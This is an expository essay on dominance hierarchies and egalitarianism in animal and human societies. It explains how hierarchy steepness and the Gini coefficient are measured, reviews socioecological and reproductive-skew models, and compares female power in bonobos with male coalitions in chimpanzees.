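# Dominance hierarchies and egalitarianism in animal and human societies

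## What dominance and egalitarianism mean and how they are measured

A dominance hierarchy is a ranking in which some group members regularly win conflicts with others and the losers give way. Most social animals live in one, including hens, paper wasps, hyenas and baboons. Among humanity's closest relatives, male chimpanzees compete for the top rank and a dominant silverback usually leads a gorilla group. Mobile human foragers, who hunt and gather and move camp several times a year, mostly have no rulers, and they tend to mock, ignore or walk away from a man who behaves like one. Rulers of kingdoms and states have far more power than any ape has over its group.

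The anthropologist Bruce Knauft described this history in 1991 as a U-shaped curve, with hierarchy high among the common ancestors of apes and humans, low during a long period of foraging, and high again in the last several thousand years. *Fiercely Egalitarian* (Thomson, Lew-Levy and colleagues, 2025), a comparison of four African hunter-gatherer groups, presents the curve and the main doubt about it. Recent foragers often live in marginal habitats and deal with farmers, so they may be a poor guide to the distant past, and some ancient foragers were settled and stratified. Hierarchy may therefore have varied more during the foraging period than Knauft's curve shows. Ape groups, forager camps and kingdoms still differ, but explaining the differences requires some care because primatologists and anthropologists use "egalitarian" to mean different things.

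### Dominance, leverage and prestige

The study of rank began with Thorleif Schjelderup-Ebbe, a Norwegian who started recording which hens pecked which at the age of ten and published the result in 1922 as a *Hackliste*, or pecking order. Some hens pecked all the others, while some were pecked by everyone. The hen that pecked was not necessarily the stronger one. According to *Universality out of order* (Holme, 2022), two hens seemed to settle which would peck the other when they first met and then kept to it, and the order could contain cycles, in which A pecks B, B pecks C and C pecks A.

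Later researchers argued for decades about whether dominance belongs to an animal or to a relationship. Some measured it by access to food or mates, which caused confusion when feeding, mating and aggression turned out not to correlate. Strauss, Curley and colleagues (2022), in *The centennial of the pecking order*, credit Carlos Drews with the definition most biologists now accept. He defined dominance as a pattern in the repeated aggressive encounters between two individuals, in which the same one consistently wins and the other yields by default instead of escalating. A hen is therefore dominant only over particular other hens, and her rank summarizes many such relationships.

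Fighting ability, by contrast, belongs to the individual. It often helps an animal gain rank, as body size does for male elephant seals. But spotted hyenas inherit their mothers' rank, and in many species an animal that has just won a fight becomes more likely to win the next one, so early luck can lead to lasting differences in rank.

Besides force, power can come from leverage, prestige and coalitions. Leverage is control over something that others need and cannot take by force, such as an animal's willing help. A subordinate's leverage depends on its outside option, meaning what it would get by leaving or refusing to cooperate. A dominant animal that needs its followers therefore has to leave them enough to make staying worthwhile. Prestige is influence that people freely grant to someone with knowledge or skill worth learning from. A coalition is two or more individuals who act together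 in a conflict against others, and it can defeat an opponent whom none of its members could beat alone.

### David's score and steepness

Two groups can have the same rank order even if the higher-ranked animal wins every fight in one group and only slightly more than half in the other. Steepness measures how much the chance of winning conflicts changes from one rank to the next, from 0 (no difference) to 1 (the higher-ranked animal always wins). Researchers used the idea loosely until *Measuring and testing the steepness of dominance hierarchies* (de Vries, Stevens and Vervaecke, 2006) gave it a formula.

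The calculation starts from a table of who beat whom. For each pair, the observer works out the share of fights that each member won. An animal's winning shares add up to *w* and its losing shares to *l*. These sums ignore the quality of the opponents, so the method adds *w₂*, in which each winning share is multiplied by that opponent's own *w*, and *l₂*, in which each losing share is multiplied by that opponent's own *l*. Beating a frequent winner then counts for more than beating a frequent loser. David's score, named after the statistician H. A. David, is

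DS = *w* + *w₂* − *l* − *l₂*

In a group of N animals, David's score can range from −N(N − 1)/2 to +N(N − 1)/2. Adding N(N − 1)/2 and dividing by N gives a normalised score between 0 and N − 1. Researchers plot the normalised scores against rank and fit a straight line. The steepness of the hierarchy is the absolute value of the line's slope.

In a group of three animals ranked A, B, C, suppose the higher-ranked member of each pair wins 75% of the fights. A's winning share is 0.75 against both B and C, so its *w* is 1.5 and its *l* is 0.5. For B, *w* and *l* are both 1, and for C, *w* is 0.5 and *l* is 1.5. A's *w₂* is 0.75 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 1.125, and its *l₂* is 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 1.5 = 0.625. A's David's score is therefore 1.5 + 1.125 − 0.5 − 0.625 = 1.5, and its normalised score is (1.5 + 3)/3 = 1.5. The same steps give normalised scores of 1 for B and 0.5 for C. The normalised score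 falls by 0.5 with each step down the ranks, so the steepness is 0.5.

| The higher-ranked animal wins | A | B | C | Steepness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| every fight | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 75% of fights | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 50% of fights | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

If every pair has fought, the normalised score equals *w*, the number of group mates an animal could expect to beat if it fought each once. The weights therefore change the result only when some pairs never fought. If the higher animal wins with the same probability *p* in every pair, steepness is 2*p* − 1 whatever the size of the group.

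The raw share of fights won is 1 whether an animal wins its only fight against another or wins ten out of ten. De Vries and his colleagues therefore replaced it with (wins + 0.5)/(fights + 1), which gives 0.75 for a single victory and about 0.95 for ten. This correction lowers steepness considerably when there are few fights. If A, B and C fight once per pair and the higher-ranked animal always wins, the corrected steepness is only 0.5, but after ten such fights per pair it is about 0.91. In a group of seven bonobos, the raw steepness was 0.74 and the corrected steepness was 0.63.

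Steepness is also distinct from linearity, the degree to which a group forms a consistent ranking, so that if A beats B and B beats C, A also beats C. De Vries and colleagues constructed an example of seven animals with almost perfect linearity (0.946 out of a maximum of 1) but a steepness of only 0.362, which was not significantly higher than random fights would produce.

A difference in steepness between two groups may partly reflect how long each was observed. In *Dominance hierarchies are structured similarly in females and males across primate groups*, Spicher, Huchard and Lukas (2026) used a newer statistical method to calculate steepness from 156 tables of fights and submissions in 38 primate species. Steepness rose with the number of recorded interactions and with group size, and fell where many pairs had no recorded interaction. Average steepness was high throughout, at 0.84 for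 the monkeys of Africa and Asia, 0.80 for those of the Americas and 0.76 for apes, and very few groups were below 0.5.

### What biologists mean by despotic and egalitarian

Primatologists often use "despotic" for steep and strictly ordered hierarchies and "egalitarian" for shallow and loosely ordered ones, a usage that goes back to Carel van Schaik in 1989. The standard examples are two macaque species. Female rhesus macaques have steep hierarchies and rarely reconcile after a fight, while female Tonkean macaques often fight back when attacked and frequently reconcile. Balasubramaniam, Dittmar and colleagues (2012), in *Hierarchical steepness and phylogenetic models*, measured steepness and counteraggression, the percentage of attacks that the victim immediately returns, in 14 groups from nine macaque species. Closely related species tended to be similar on both measures, in captivity and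 in the wild, which suggests that ancestry partly shapes a species' dominance style.

An "egalitarian" macaque group still has a dominance hierarchy. The term means only that the outcomes of fights are less predictable.

Steepness is also a poor guide to which animals get the most food. Other biologists have used "despotic" for groups in which high-ranking animals have a large share of food, mates or decisions. Huang, Arlet and colleagues (2024), in *Relationship between dominance hierarchy steepness and rank-relatedness of benefits in primates*, tested whether steeper hierarchies are more despotic in this sense, using 153 data points from 27 species. They looked at fecundity, infant survival, mating and feeding, and computed steepness in four ways. A steeper hierarchy did not predict a closer link between rank and benefits under any of the four measures. Huang and colleagues suggest that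 subordinates get around higher-ranking animals, for instance by feeding at poorer sites where nobody challenges them, and that friendships and alliances also bring benefits. Macaques make up a large part of the sample, so the result may not hold across all primates.

I would not discard steepness on this evidence, because it is related to how animals treat one another. Among bonobos, grooming went both ways in groups with shallow hierarchies and was more one-sided in groups with steep ones. But I would use "steep" only to describe contests and "despotic" only to describe the benefits of rank.

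### Egalitarian societies and the kinds of equality

Anthropologists use "egalitarian" differently. They apply it to societies whose members prevent one another from gaining lasting power, though they may be unequal in other respects. Members do this by levelling, which is any action that reduces the power, wealth or standing of someone else who has too much of it. For example, people tease a proud hunter about his kill, disobey an order, or move to another camp. James Woodburn, who worked among the Hadza of Tanzania, stressed that people actively assert this kind of equality, so it is more than the absence of rank. Christopher Boehm calls such a group a reverse dominance hierarchy because the rank and file jointly dominate anyone who tries to lead by force. If one man in a camp could beat any other in a fight, a table of fights would show a steep hierarchy, but the camp would still be egalitarian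 if the others stood together against him. Macaque groups with shallow hierarchies involve no such joint effort.

Woodburn also distinguished immediate-return forager economies, in which people consume food soon after getting it, from delayed-return ones, in which they store food or invest labour for later. People in delayed-return economies therefore have assets to own and reasons to depend on those who own them. Woodburn found the strongest equality in immediate-return groups.

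David Graeber and David Wengrow complained in 2021 that it is not clear what "egalitarian society" should mean. Much of the trouble comes from the word "equality", which can refer to outcomes (people end up with similar amounts of food or goods), standing (nobody ranks as anybody's inferior) or freedom from command (nobody can make another adult obey). A group can have one kind of equality without another. Conscripts may get the same rations and pay while having to obey orders. Citizens of a modern state may be equal before the law and very unequal in wealth. In many forager groups, a respected person leads discussions and has higher standing than others, but, as Thomson and colleagues note, people can ignore, disobey or replace a leader who oversteps.

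Equal outcomes can conflict with freedom. In *Egalitarianism*, an anthropological encyclopedia entry, Laws (2022) describes "demand sharing", in which anyone may claim a share of what another person has. A strict duty to hand things over would leave people little autonomy, but in practice they can refuse, or hide their goods so that nobody asks. Laws considers this part of how such societies work, not a sign that they are breaking down.

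Stibbard-Hawkes and von Rueden (2025), in *Egalitarianism is not Equality*, go furthest in separating egalitarianism from equality. They found that societies with a reputation for equality are often unequal in seven respects: bodily capacities, social ties, leadership, gender, age and knowledge, material wealth and land, and reproduction. They propose defining an egalitarian society by its process, as one where circumstances let most individuals secure their own access to resources, status and autonomy. Under this definition, a society can be egalitarian even if the arrangement serves some people badly. Meliou and Ramoglou, in *Egalitarianism is not uniform*, object on this point that favourable circumstances do not give everyone the same opportunities. For example, even in some groups with open access to food, people control whom their relatives marry.

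### The Gini coefficient

Equality of outcomes is the easiest of these to quantify. The Gini coefficient measures inequality from 0 (everyone has the same amount) to 1 (one person has everything). It is the average difference in holdings between two people picked at random, divided by twice the average holding.

Suppose four people own 2, 4, 6 and 8 goats, an average of 5. There are sixteen ways to pick one person and then another, if the same person can be picked twice. The differences in goats owned across these sixteen pairs add up to 40, an average of 2.5. Dividing 2.5 by twice the average number of goats, or 10, gives a Gini coefficient of 0.25. If each person owned 5 goats, the coefficient would be 0. If one person owned all 20, it would be 0.75, the maximum for four people. The maximum for n people is (n − 1)/n, which approaches 1 as the group grows.

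Thomson and colleagues cite an estimate that the richest 1% of people own 44.5% of the world's wealth. If wealth were split evenly within that 1% and within the other 99%, the Gini coefficient would be about 0.44. The true figure must be higher, because wealth is also unequal within those groups.

The coefficient describes a distribution at one moment, not how it arose or how long it will last. Four hunters whose luck rotates can show the same inequality on any given day as four families whose heirs keep the same places for generations. The coefficient also has no fixed relationship to steepness. If food were plentiful and scattered, animals A, B and C could have a steepness of 1 and still eat the same amount.

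### Two explanations of fairness among equals

One explanation for why some societies restrain would-be rulers and share what they have is that egalitarian fairness is a recurrent and stable result of social intelligence. Creatures that live together, remember one another's conduct and can talk things over will tend to find that fair dealing works, and will come to value it. The other explanation is that egalitarian fairness results from parity of power, where each party, alone or with allies, can seriously harm any other. David Hume made a version of this argument about justice in the eighteenth century. For anthropologists, as Laws puts it, the question is whether people in these societies simply share certain values or are compelled by mutual vulnerability.

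Strategic fairness is sharing because refusal, punishment or loss of reputation would leave the sharer worse off. Intrinsic fairness is sharing because the sharer prefers a fair result, even with nothing to gain or lose by it. Smith, Stibbard-Hawkes and colleagues (2025), in *The 'I' in Egalitarianism*, report that many anthropologists and economists believe people have strong, universal preferences for equality with deep evolutionary roots. In their own work with the Hadza, people were averse to inequality mainly when they had less than others, which fits the strategic account better.

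People's motives alone can't show whether fairness depends on social intelligence or on equal power. A sincere preference for fairness could have arisen only because, for a very long time, nobody was strong enough to do without it, and it might last for a generation or much longer after those conditions end. The most informative cases are therefore those in which power becomes unequal while people remain as intelligent and sociable as before. If fairness depends on social intelligence, it should mostly survive the change, but if it depends on equal power, it should decline as the strong discover that they no longer need anyone's consent.

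## How food and the option to leave shape rank in animal groups

Closely related animals can live under very different hierarchies, which helps to separate the effects of power from those of intelligence. The common squirrel monkey of Peru and the red-backed squirrel monkey of Costa Rica live in groups of similar size, eat similar food and face similar predators. Peruvian females have strict ranks and support their kin in fights, while Costa Rican females have no clear ranks and rarely form coalitions. But in Peru the monkeys feed in fairly large fruit trees, where one animal can push another off a good spot. In Costa Rica they mostly use wide stands of small fruit trees with tiny crops, where the winner of a fight gains almost nothing. *The evolution of female social relationships in nonhuman primates* (Sterck, Watts and van Schaik, 1997) reports that contests over food were more than 70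 times as common in Peru.

Socioecological models are theories that explain rank in terms of food and danger. They deal mainly with females, whose breeding depends heavily on what they eat.

### From predators and food to rank

Isbell and Young (2002), in *Ecological models of female social relationships in primates*, trace such models to one Richard Wrangham published in 1980. Wrangham thought females live together to defend good food patches from other groups. Relatives make the best allies for this, so females stay for life in the group where they were born. If the patches also vary in quality, females compete within the group for the best ones and form stable ranks, which daughters inherit from their mothers. Where food is evenly spread or comes in small clumps, females move between groups and their ranks are weak.

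Researchers soon found problems with this division into two types. Female patas monkeys stay in their birth group and fight neighbouring groups, as Wrangham expected, but have weak ranks. Under his account, females in larger groups should also have more young, at least up to some group size, because larger groups win more fights over food. But in many of the species he had in mind, birth rates fall as groups grow.

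Carel van Schaik's 1989 model explains group living as a defense against predators. A group notices a leopard sooner than a lone monkey does, and each member is less likely to be the one caught. But group members also compete for food, in two ways. In scramble competition, an animal loses food because others have already eaten it, and everyone's share shrinks about equally. In contest competition, some animals keep others away from food, which is possible when the food comes in patches small enough to control and rich enough to be worth fighting over.

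Where females contest food, winning regularly brings benefits, and females settle into clear ranks. They also back their relatives, which places kin close together in the hierarchy. A female who left would lose these allies and meet united resistance from the females of any group she tried to join, so she stays. According to Sterck and her colleagues, this leads to more contests, because groups whose members cannot leave one at a time grow well past their best size before they split, and larger groups have more contests. Where food is evenly spread, ranks and alliances bring little benefit, and a female can move to another group with little disadvantage.

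### Four types of female society

Groups also fight each other over food. If a high-ranking female takes too much, her subordinates have less reason to help her in these fights, so she does better to let them eat. Sterck and colleagues combined contests within and between groups into four types.

| Type | Contests within the group | Contests between groups | Do females stay? | Ranks among females | Example |
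|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dispersal-Egalitarian | weak | weak | no | weak or absent | mountain gorilla |
| Resident-Nepotistic | strong | weak | yes | strict, with kin alliances | long-tailed macaque |
| Resident-Nepotistic-Tolerant | strong | strong | yes | clear, but subordinates get access to food | crested macaque of Sulawesi |
| Resident-Egalitarian | weak | strong | yes | weak | patas monkey |

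"Egalitarian" in these labels means only that ranks are weak or absent. Sterck and her colleagues also put chimpanzees and bonobos in the first type, although bonobo females fit it awkwardly because they often act together.

The behaviours cluster roughly as the model predicts. None of the 25 species with data from the wild combined regular movement of females between groups with clear ranks and frequent coalitions. High rank also seems to bring more offspring where contests are strong. Long-tailed macaque females of above-average rank had 21% more births than those below average, compared with 9% in mountain gorillas and 2% in Thomas langurs, a leaf-eating monkey whose females also change groups.

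Such patterns do not show that food is the cause, and almost nobody had measured the size of food patches. Comparisons between closely related species, or between groups of one species, provide better evidence. Baboons in an East African savanna, where some food is concentrated, pushed one another off food 61 times as often as baboons in a mountain grassland with scattered food. The mountain baboons had no clear hierarchy, but they also had no predators and could spread out safely, so food may not be the only reason for the difference. In Kenya, rank affected breeding in a group of vervet monkeys that relied on clumped food, but not in a second group with more evenly spread food. When experimenters gave piles of food to female hamadryas baboons, which normally have weak ranks, the females formed a linear hierarchy. The losers still often fought back and never developed formal signals of submission.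 A change in food can apparently produce part of the pattern within an animal's lifetime, but not all of it.

Lionesses form no dominance hierarchy even though their food is highly clumped, which suggests that something else also affects rank. They need one another to hold territory and to protect cubs from strange males, and their teeth and claws may make it too dangerous to escalate a dispute.

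### How much a despot can take

In 1983 Sandra Vehrencamp proposed a theory of despotic and egalitarian societies in which a dominant animal can take only so much before its subordinates would do better by leaving. Later models of reproductive skew, the unequal division of breeding within a group, defined this limit precisely.

Suppose a dominant animal living alone would raise 1 unit of offspring. A subordinate would raise *x* alone, and the two together would raise *k*. The subordinate's share of the joint output is *p*. Their relatedness is *r*, which is 0 for strangers and 0.5 for full sisters. Since relatives carry many of the same genes, a relative's offspring count *r* times as much as one's own in natural selection.

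If the subordinate stays, it gets *pk* of its own and (1 − *p*)*k* through its relative, for a total value of *pk* + *r*(1 − *p*)*k*. If it leaves, the total is *x* + *r*, because the dominant then raises 1 alone. Staying is at least as good when

*p* ≥ [*x* − *r*(*k* − 1)] / [*k*(1 − *r*)]

An unrelated subordinate needs a share of at least *x*/*k* to stay, where *x* is what it could raise alone and *k* is what the pair raise together. If the pair raise 1.5, a subordinate that could raise 0.3 alone needs a share of 0.2, while one that could raise 0.6 needs 0.4. The dominant must therefore give up more when the subordinate has a better outside option. Kinship can lower the share needed. A full sister who could raise 0.3 alone would stay for a share of only about 0.07, because she also gains from the young that her sister raises.

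The dominant has an outside option too. If it gives a stranger 40% of the pair's output of 1.5, it keeps 0.9, which is less than the 1 it could raise alone, so it would do better to drive the stranger out. Whatever their relatedness, the two can strike a bargain only if they produce at least as much together as they would apart, which means *k* must be at least 1 + *x*. With *k* at 1.5, the dominant does better without any subordinate whose outside option is above 0.5. The threat to leave protects a subordinate only if the dominant would be worse off without it.

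The formula gives the smallest share that keeps a subordinate in the group, assuming the dominant decides how to divide the offspring. Other skew models give the subordinate more control and calculate the most it can claim before the dominant evicts it. For strangers with *x* at 0.3 and *k* at 1.5, that is a third, which leaves the dominant with exactly 1, the number it would raise alone. Any share between 0.2 and 0.33 would leave both at least as well off as they would be alone, and the actual split depends on who has more power within the group. This is hard to test in the wild because *x* is what an animal would have raised if it had left, which nobody can observe for one that stayed.

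Cases where leaving has become difficult fit the general idea. Hanuman langurs in areas heavily disturbed by people have linear female hierarchies, and rank strongly affects how many young a female raises. Sterck and her colleagues think such populations were more equal until people broke up the habitat and removed predators. Monkeys then filled the remaining space, groups became unusually large, and residents fought off females who tried to join. Costa Rican mantled howler monkeys show a similar pattern, with infant survival closely following the mother's rank. Neither population has the kin alliances that normally go with steep ranks. Sterck and her colleagues added crowding to the model partly to account for such exceptions, so these cases are not independent tests of it.

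Marmosets and tamarins breed cooperatively. Leaving the group is hard, and there are few places to breed. Subordinate females often help to raise the dominant female's young and usually have none themselves. If they do give birth, the dominant female may kill the infant. Farmers who cannot leave their fields behind may have similarly poor alternatives to staying.

### Does aggression predict despotism?

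The models depend on food being "clumped", and Isbell and Young complain that researchers rarely measure clumping or agree on what it means. A patch that is small for a baboon troop may be large for a pair of monkeys. Isbell and Young suggest measuring how long an animal takes to finish the food at one spot. A higher-ranking animal has time to take over a fruit cluster that lasts ten minutes, but not a berry that another animal swallows immediately.

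Without such measurements, many researchers have used diet as a stand-in for competition, assuming that fruit grows in patches worth fighting over while leaves are everywhere. Wheeler, Scarry and Koenig (2013), in *Rates of agonism among female primates*, tested this in 44 wild groups from 23 species. Females had an average of 0.61 hostile interactions per hour, counting threats and submissive retreats as well as attacks. Fruit-eaters had fewer than leaf-eaters in the raw comparison, and the difference disappeared after the researchers allowed for shared ancestry. Group size predicted the rate much better, explaining about a third of the variation. These results are evidence against using diet to measure competition, but weaker evidence against the socioecological models, because leaves can also grow in patches worth defending.

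Koenig, Scarry and colleagues (2013), in *Variation in grouping patterns, mating systems, and social structure*, tested a later step in the argument, that if contests produce clear ranks, groups with more aggression should have more one-sided relationships. They compared hostile interactions per hour with directional consistency, which is 0 if both members of each pair win equally often and 1 if the same one always wins. The sample was 22 wild groups from 16 species, each with at least six adult females. The rate of aggression explained only about 10% of the variation in consistency, and a link that weak could easily arise by chance (P = 0.144, or 0.101 after allowing for shared ancestry among the species).

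The model did somewhat better within parts of the primate family tree. Among the 14 groups of cercopithecines, the subfamily that includes macaques and baboons, aggression explained 22% of the variation (P = 0.087). Among the other eight groups it explained 48% (P = 0.058). Both relationships were in the predicted direction, but neither met the usual significance threshold of 0.05. The eight groups also included American monkeys, leaf monkeys and an ape, so they hardly test the model within one family. Koenig and colleagues suggest that the model may explain differences among close relatives better than differences across all primates. Their data are consistent with this but do not establish it.

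Counting fights may be the wrong way to test whether food shapes rank. A subordinate that is sure to lose may stay away from a dominant's food, so a very unequal group can have few fights. *An Individual-Oriented Model on the Emergence of Support in Fights* lists less frequent aggression among the traits that distinguish despotic macaques from egalitarian ones. If that holds more widely, the poor correlation that Koenig and his colleagues found is weak evidence either way. The models also become harder to refute, because their supporters have predicted frequent fights under despotism in some versions and rare ones in others.

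### Ancestry or ecology in macaques

Researchers have worked mainly with macaques to test a rival explanation, that a species' social style depends largely on its ancestry. Primatologists sort macaque social styles into four grades. *Small group size promotes more egalitarian societies* describes rhesus and Japanese macaques as grade 1, with severe aggression and strong favouritism towards kin, and Tonkean and moor macaques as grade 4, with milder aggression and weaker favouritism.

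According to the ancestry explanation, ecology may have shaped these styles long ago, but the traits then became so closely linked that they now respond little to local conditions. If so, species should differ more than groups of the same species do, and closely related species should be alike. Balasubramaniam and colleagues found that related macaque species were similar, and that steepness and counteraggression differed between species but only inconsistently between groups of the same species. These findings fit the explanation, but the sample was small, and related species may also be alike because they have long lived in similar habitats.

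Either ecology or shared ancestry could explain why the macaques on the Indonesian island of Sulawesi are tolerant. Sterck and her colleagues attribute the crested macaque's tolerance to fights between groups in lean seasons, when high-ranking females need help. But the Tonkean and moor macaques are close relatives from the same island, so all of these species may have inherited their tolerance from one ancestor. Because tolerance may have evolved only once on Sulawesi, the island's macaques alone can't show which explanation is right.

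In their larger comparison, Spicher and colleagues found that ancestry affected hierarchy steepness only in females. Closely related species had similar female steepness, with an estimated ancestry effect of 0.81 on a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 is what gradual evolution along the family tree would produce. The estimate for males was close to zero, but the data covered only 21 species for males, against 34 for females, so the analysis could have missed a weaker effect. Average steepness was almost the same for males (0.81) and females (0.84), which doesn't fit well with the older idea that competition over mates and competition over food produce differently shaped hierarchies. The researchers also found that directional consistency falls as observers record more interactions, which makes it a weaker alternative to steepness.

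### Does a steep hierarchy make rank more valuable?

If clumped food makes hierarchies steep because winners eat more, high rank should bring greater benefits in steep hierarchies than in shallow ones. Huang and colleagues found no such link, which counts against this part of the models. Their evidence is limited, though, because only 41 of their 153 data points concerned births or infant survival. The other 112 concerned mating or feeding, which do not always lead to more offspring.

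The researchers compared each of eight statistical models with a version that left out steepness but kept factors such as sex, captivity and study length. Including steepness did not significantly improve any of the models (the lowest P value was 0.08). Restricting the analysis to 99 data points from groups with clearly linear hierarchies did not change this result. Much of the variation remained unexplained, so something other than steepness matters a good deal. In crested macaques, the top male's share of the young ranged from 29% to 100% in different groups and years.

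In a computer simulation that Huang and colleagues discuss, clumped food gave dominant animals more energy than subordinates, as the socioecological models predict, but did not necessarily make the hierarchy steeper. Another simulation found that dominants stop interfering with subordinates' food or mating when the disadvantages are too great or interference seldom works, even though the ranks remain clear. According to Strauss and colleagues, how much animals benefit from high rank also depends on whether subordinates can leave.

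Berghänel, Marshall-Pescini and Range, in *Socioecology and the role of scramble competition*, propose a larger role for leaving by combining the primate models with the resource dispersion hypothesis, which biologists developed for carnivores. An animal has to hold a territory large enough to feed it in the worst season, so in most seasons there is food to spare, and others can live there with little loss to the owner. When food runs short, some of them have to leave. Berghänel and colleagues argue that even where food is too spread out to monopolise, rank can decide who must leave, so a dominant can grant or withhold permission to stay. The older models treat rank as pointless in those conditions.

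Their account also separates tolerance from equality. In an egalitarian group no animal can monopolise the food, while in a tolerant group the dominants could but hold back because they need their subordinates' help. Tolerant groups should have frequent but mild aggression, with subordinates often fighting back, while egalitarian and strictly despotic groups should have little aggression. This would explain why counting fights did not identify the despotic groups. The revision is theoretical, and testing it directly would require measuring food patches and estimating what subordinates could get elsewhere.

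## Female coalitions in bonobos and male dominance in chimpanzees

Models that explain female rank by food put chimpanzees and bonobos in the same class, but the two species differ sharply in which sex holds power. Their ancestors split roughly 1.5 to 2.6 million years ago (Butovskaya 2020, *Primates as living links to our past*), and the Congo River now separates them. Both live in communities of several males and several females that break up into smaller, changing parties. Males are larger than females in both species and usually stay in the community where they were born, while females leave to join another.

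A male chimpanzee outranks every female in his community before he is fully grown. Female bonobos often win conflicts with males, hold some of the top ranks and usually control the most valuable food, such as a fresh kill. They are mostly unrelated immigrants, so kinship can't explain their position, but the two species do form different alliances. Most chimpanzee alliances are between males, as *Sex-specific association patterns in bonobos and chimpanzees reflect species differences in cooperation* describes, whereas in bonobos the most common are between females. Bonobo males rarely help one another, and a male's main supporter is his mother.

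### How male chimpanzees use allies

Mouginot, Wilson and colleagues (2024), in *Differences in expression of male aggression between wild bonobos and chimpanzees*, followed 14 male chimpanzees at Gombe in Tanzania and 12 male bonobos at Kokolopori in the Democratic Republic of Congo. The chimpanzees acted in a coalition in 13.2% of their attacks (54 of 407) and the bonobos in 1.0% (2 of 192). Coalitions made up 20.2% of attacks in one of the two chimpanzee communities and 3.2% in the other, which had only two males and where all the coalitions attacked females. Across both communities, 29 of the 54 coalitions attacked a female.

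Male chimpanzees often need allies to reach a high rank and to keep it. Frans de Waal described the best-known example in *Chimpanzee Politics* (1982), a study of the colony at Arnhem zoo in the Netherlands. Luit displaced the old alpha, Yeroen. Yeroen then sided with a younger male, Nikkie, and together they overthrew Luit. Nikkie became alpha but depended on Yeroen's support to keep his rank. In 1980 the pair fell out and Luit regained his position, but some weeks later Nikkie and Yeroen attacked him together and he died of his wounds.

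Wild male chimpanzees also sometimes kill adults of their own community. Butovskaya notes that the victims are usually low-ranking males, but that such violence can also occur when the male hierarchy is unstable.

An alpha male's power therefore depends on what other males will tolerate. But whenever a coalition at Arnhem overthrew the alpha, another male replaced him. In a reverse dominance hierarchy, subordinates would have kept the position empty.

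### Three explanations of female power in bonobos

One explanation for female power in bonobos is that winning a fight makes an animal more likely to win again, and losing makes it more likely to lose again. Where there are many males, they often fight one another, and some lose so often that they drop in rank below physically weaker females. A computer model called DomWorld produces this pattern. If this explanation is right for bonobos, females should have more power in communities with a higher proportion of males.

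The second explanation is that males have little control over mating. Female chimpanzees and bonobos have sexual swellings when they are likely to be fertile, but the swellings are a less reliable sign in bonobos, which ovulate outside the period of greatest swelling in about a third of cases. Swellings also last a long time, so several females often have them at once. A male who guards one female may be guarding one who isn't fertile, and he may do better by staying on good terms with several. This gives females leverage, so they should have more power when several are swollen at the same time. An earlier study found that a female bonobo was more likely to win a conflict with a male while her own swelling was at its largest.

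According to the third explanation, females gain power by attacking males together. Males learn to give way even to a lone female, so females should win more one-on-one conflicts where they form coalitions more often.

### Testing the explanations in the wild

Surbeck, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Drivers of female power in bonobos*, tested all three with records from six wild communities at three sites, covering a combined 30 years of observation across the communities. They counted a conflict as won when the victim of aggression fled, moved aside or walked away. Males submitted in 1,099 (61%) of the 1,786 conflicts between a male and a female. The share ranged from 18% in the Ekalakala community in 2016 to 100% in the Eyengo community in 1998.

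The researchers also ranked males and females together by David's score, using 15 community-years from five communities. The average female outranked 70% of the males, but the figure ranged from a third to all of them. A female held the top rank in 7 of the 15 community-years. Barbara Fruth, one of the researchers, says in the Max Planck Society's *Female bonobos keep males in check with solidarity* (2025) that females enjoy "high status rather than unchallenged dominance".

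The proportion of males varied from 24% to 57% and had no detectable link with female power (P = 0.997). The proportion of days on which at least two females had full sexual swellings ranged from 5% to 73% and also had no detectable link with female power. Only the frequency of female coalitions was related to female power in the predicted direction.

Female coalitions were rare in some communities. Observers saw one about every 11 days in Kokoalongo but only one every 204 days in Fekako. Coalitions form within seconds, for instance when a male tries to hurt an infant, and the females chase him through the trees, screaming. Fruth says the females sometimes inflict fatal injuries, but most coalitions do far less harm. In two communities between 2016 and 2018, at most two of 57 female coalitions against males injured the target. Some males nevertheless stayed away from the community for days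 or weeks afterwards.

Males were the targets of 85% of the female coalitions. Some press reports misread this number. *União feminina*, an article in the Brazilian magazine *Superinteressante*, reports that females won 85% of the conflicts between female alliances and lone males. The study gives no such success rate, and females won 61% of one-on-one conflicts.

The estimated effect is large. In one version of the analysis, the estimates imply that females win about 69% of conflicts with males at an average level of coalition activity, 83% at one standard deviation above it and 51% at one below. The evidence for this effect is less secure, because the result depends on how the analysis treats differences between communities. When the model assumed that coalitions have the same effect everywhere, they were clearly linked to conflicts won (P < 0.001) and to rank (P = 0.036). When the model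 let the effect differ between communities, the P values rose to 0.059 and 0.083, just above the usual threshold. The estimated effects barely changed, but they became less certain.

Counting only the coalitions against males gave similar estimates, with P values below 0.01 in all four versions. But in the two versions that let the effect vary, the full model did not fit significantly better than one without coalitions and swellings. Five communities are also very few for this kind of analysis. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Female bonobos gain power over males by forming aggressive coalitions* (2025), one outside expert said that the small subset of years with coalition data may limit how far the findings generalise.

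The correlation could also arise because females who already dominate males find it safer to attack them together. I find it more plausible that coalitions explain the large differences between communities, because they are a direct way for smaller animals to defeat a larger one. Records of how a male behaves towards lone females before and after a group attack would be a better test.

### Rank and aggression among male bonobos

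Male bonobos still compete with one another despite female power and the species' reputation for being peaceful. Mouginot and colleagues recorded aggressive acts involving the males they followed. The rates below are per 100 hours of observation, calculated from their totals.

| Aggressive acts | Chimpanzees at Gombe | Bonobos at Kokolopori |
|---|---|---|
| Between males | 5.9 | 20.7 |
| By males against females | 2.9 | 0.8 |
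| By females against males | 0.2 | 4.0 |
| Total | 8.9 | 25.5 |

The overall rate of aggression between males was 2.8 times as high in bonobos as in chimpanzees, and the rate of attacks with physical contact was 3.0 times as high. Male bonobos also have steeper hierarchies than male chimpanzees, and fatherhood is more concentrated among a few males. At Kokolopori, the two males with the highest rates of contact aggression fathered 80% of the offspring that the studied males sired. *Comparable Overall Copulation Rates Yet Rank-Biased Access to Likely Fertile Females* reports that high-ranking males at Wamba, another bonobo site, had better access to the females most likely to be fertile, although researchers had expected the overlap in female swellings to spread fatherhood more evenly.

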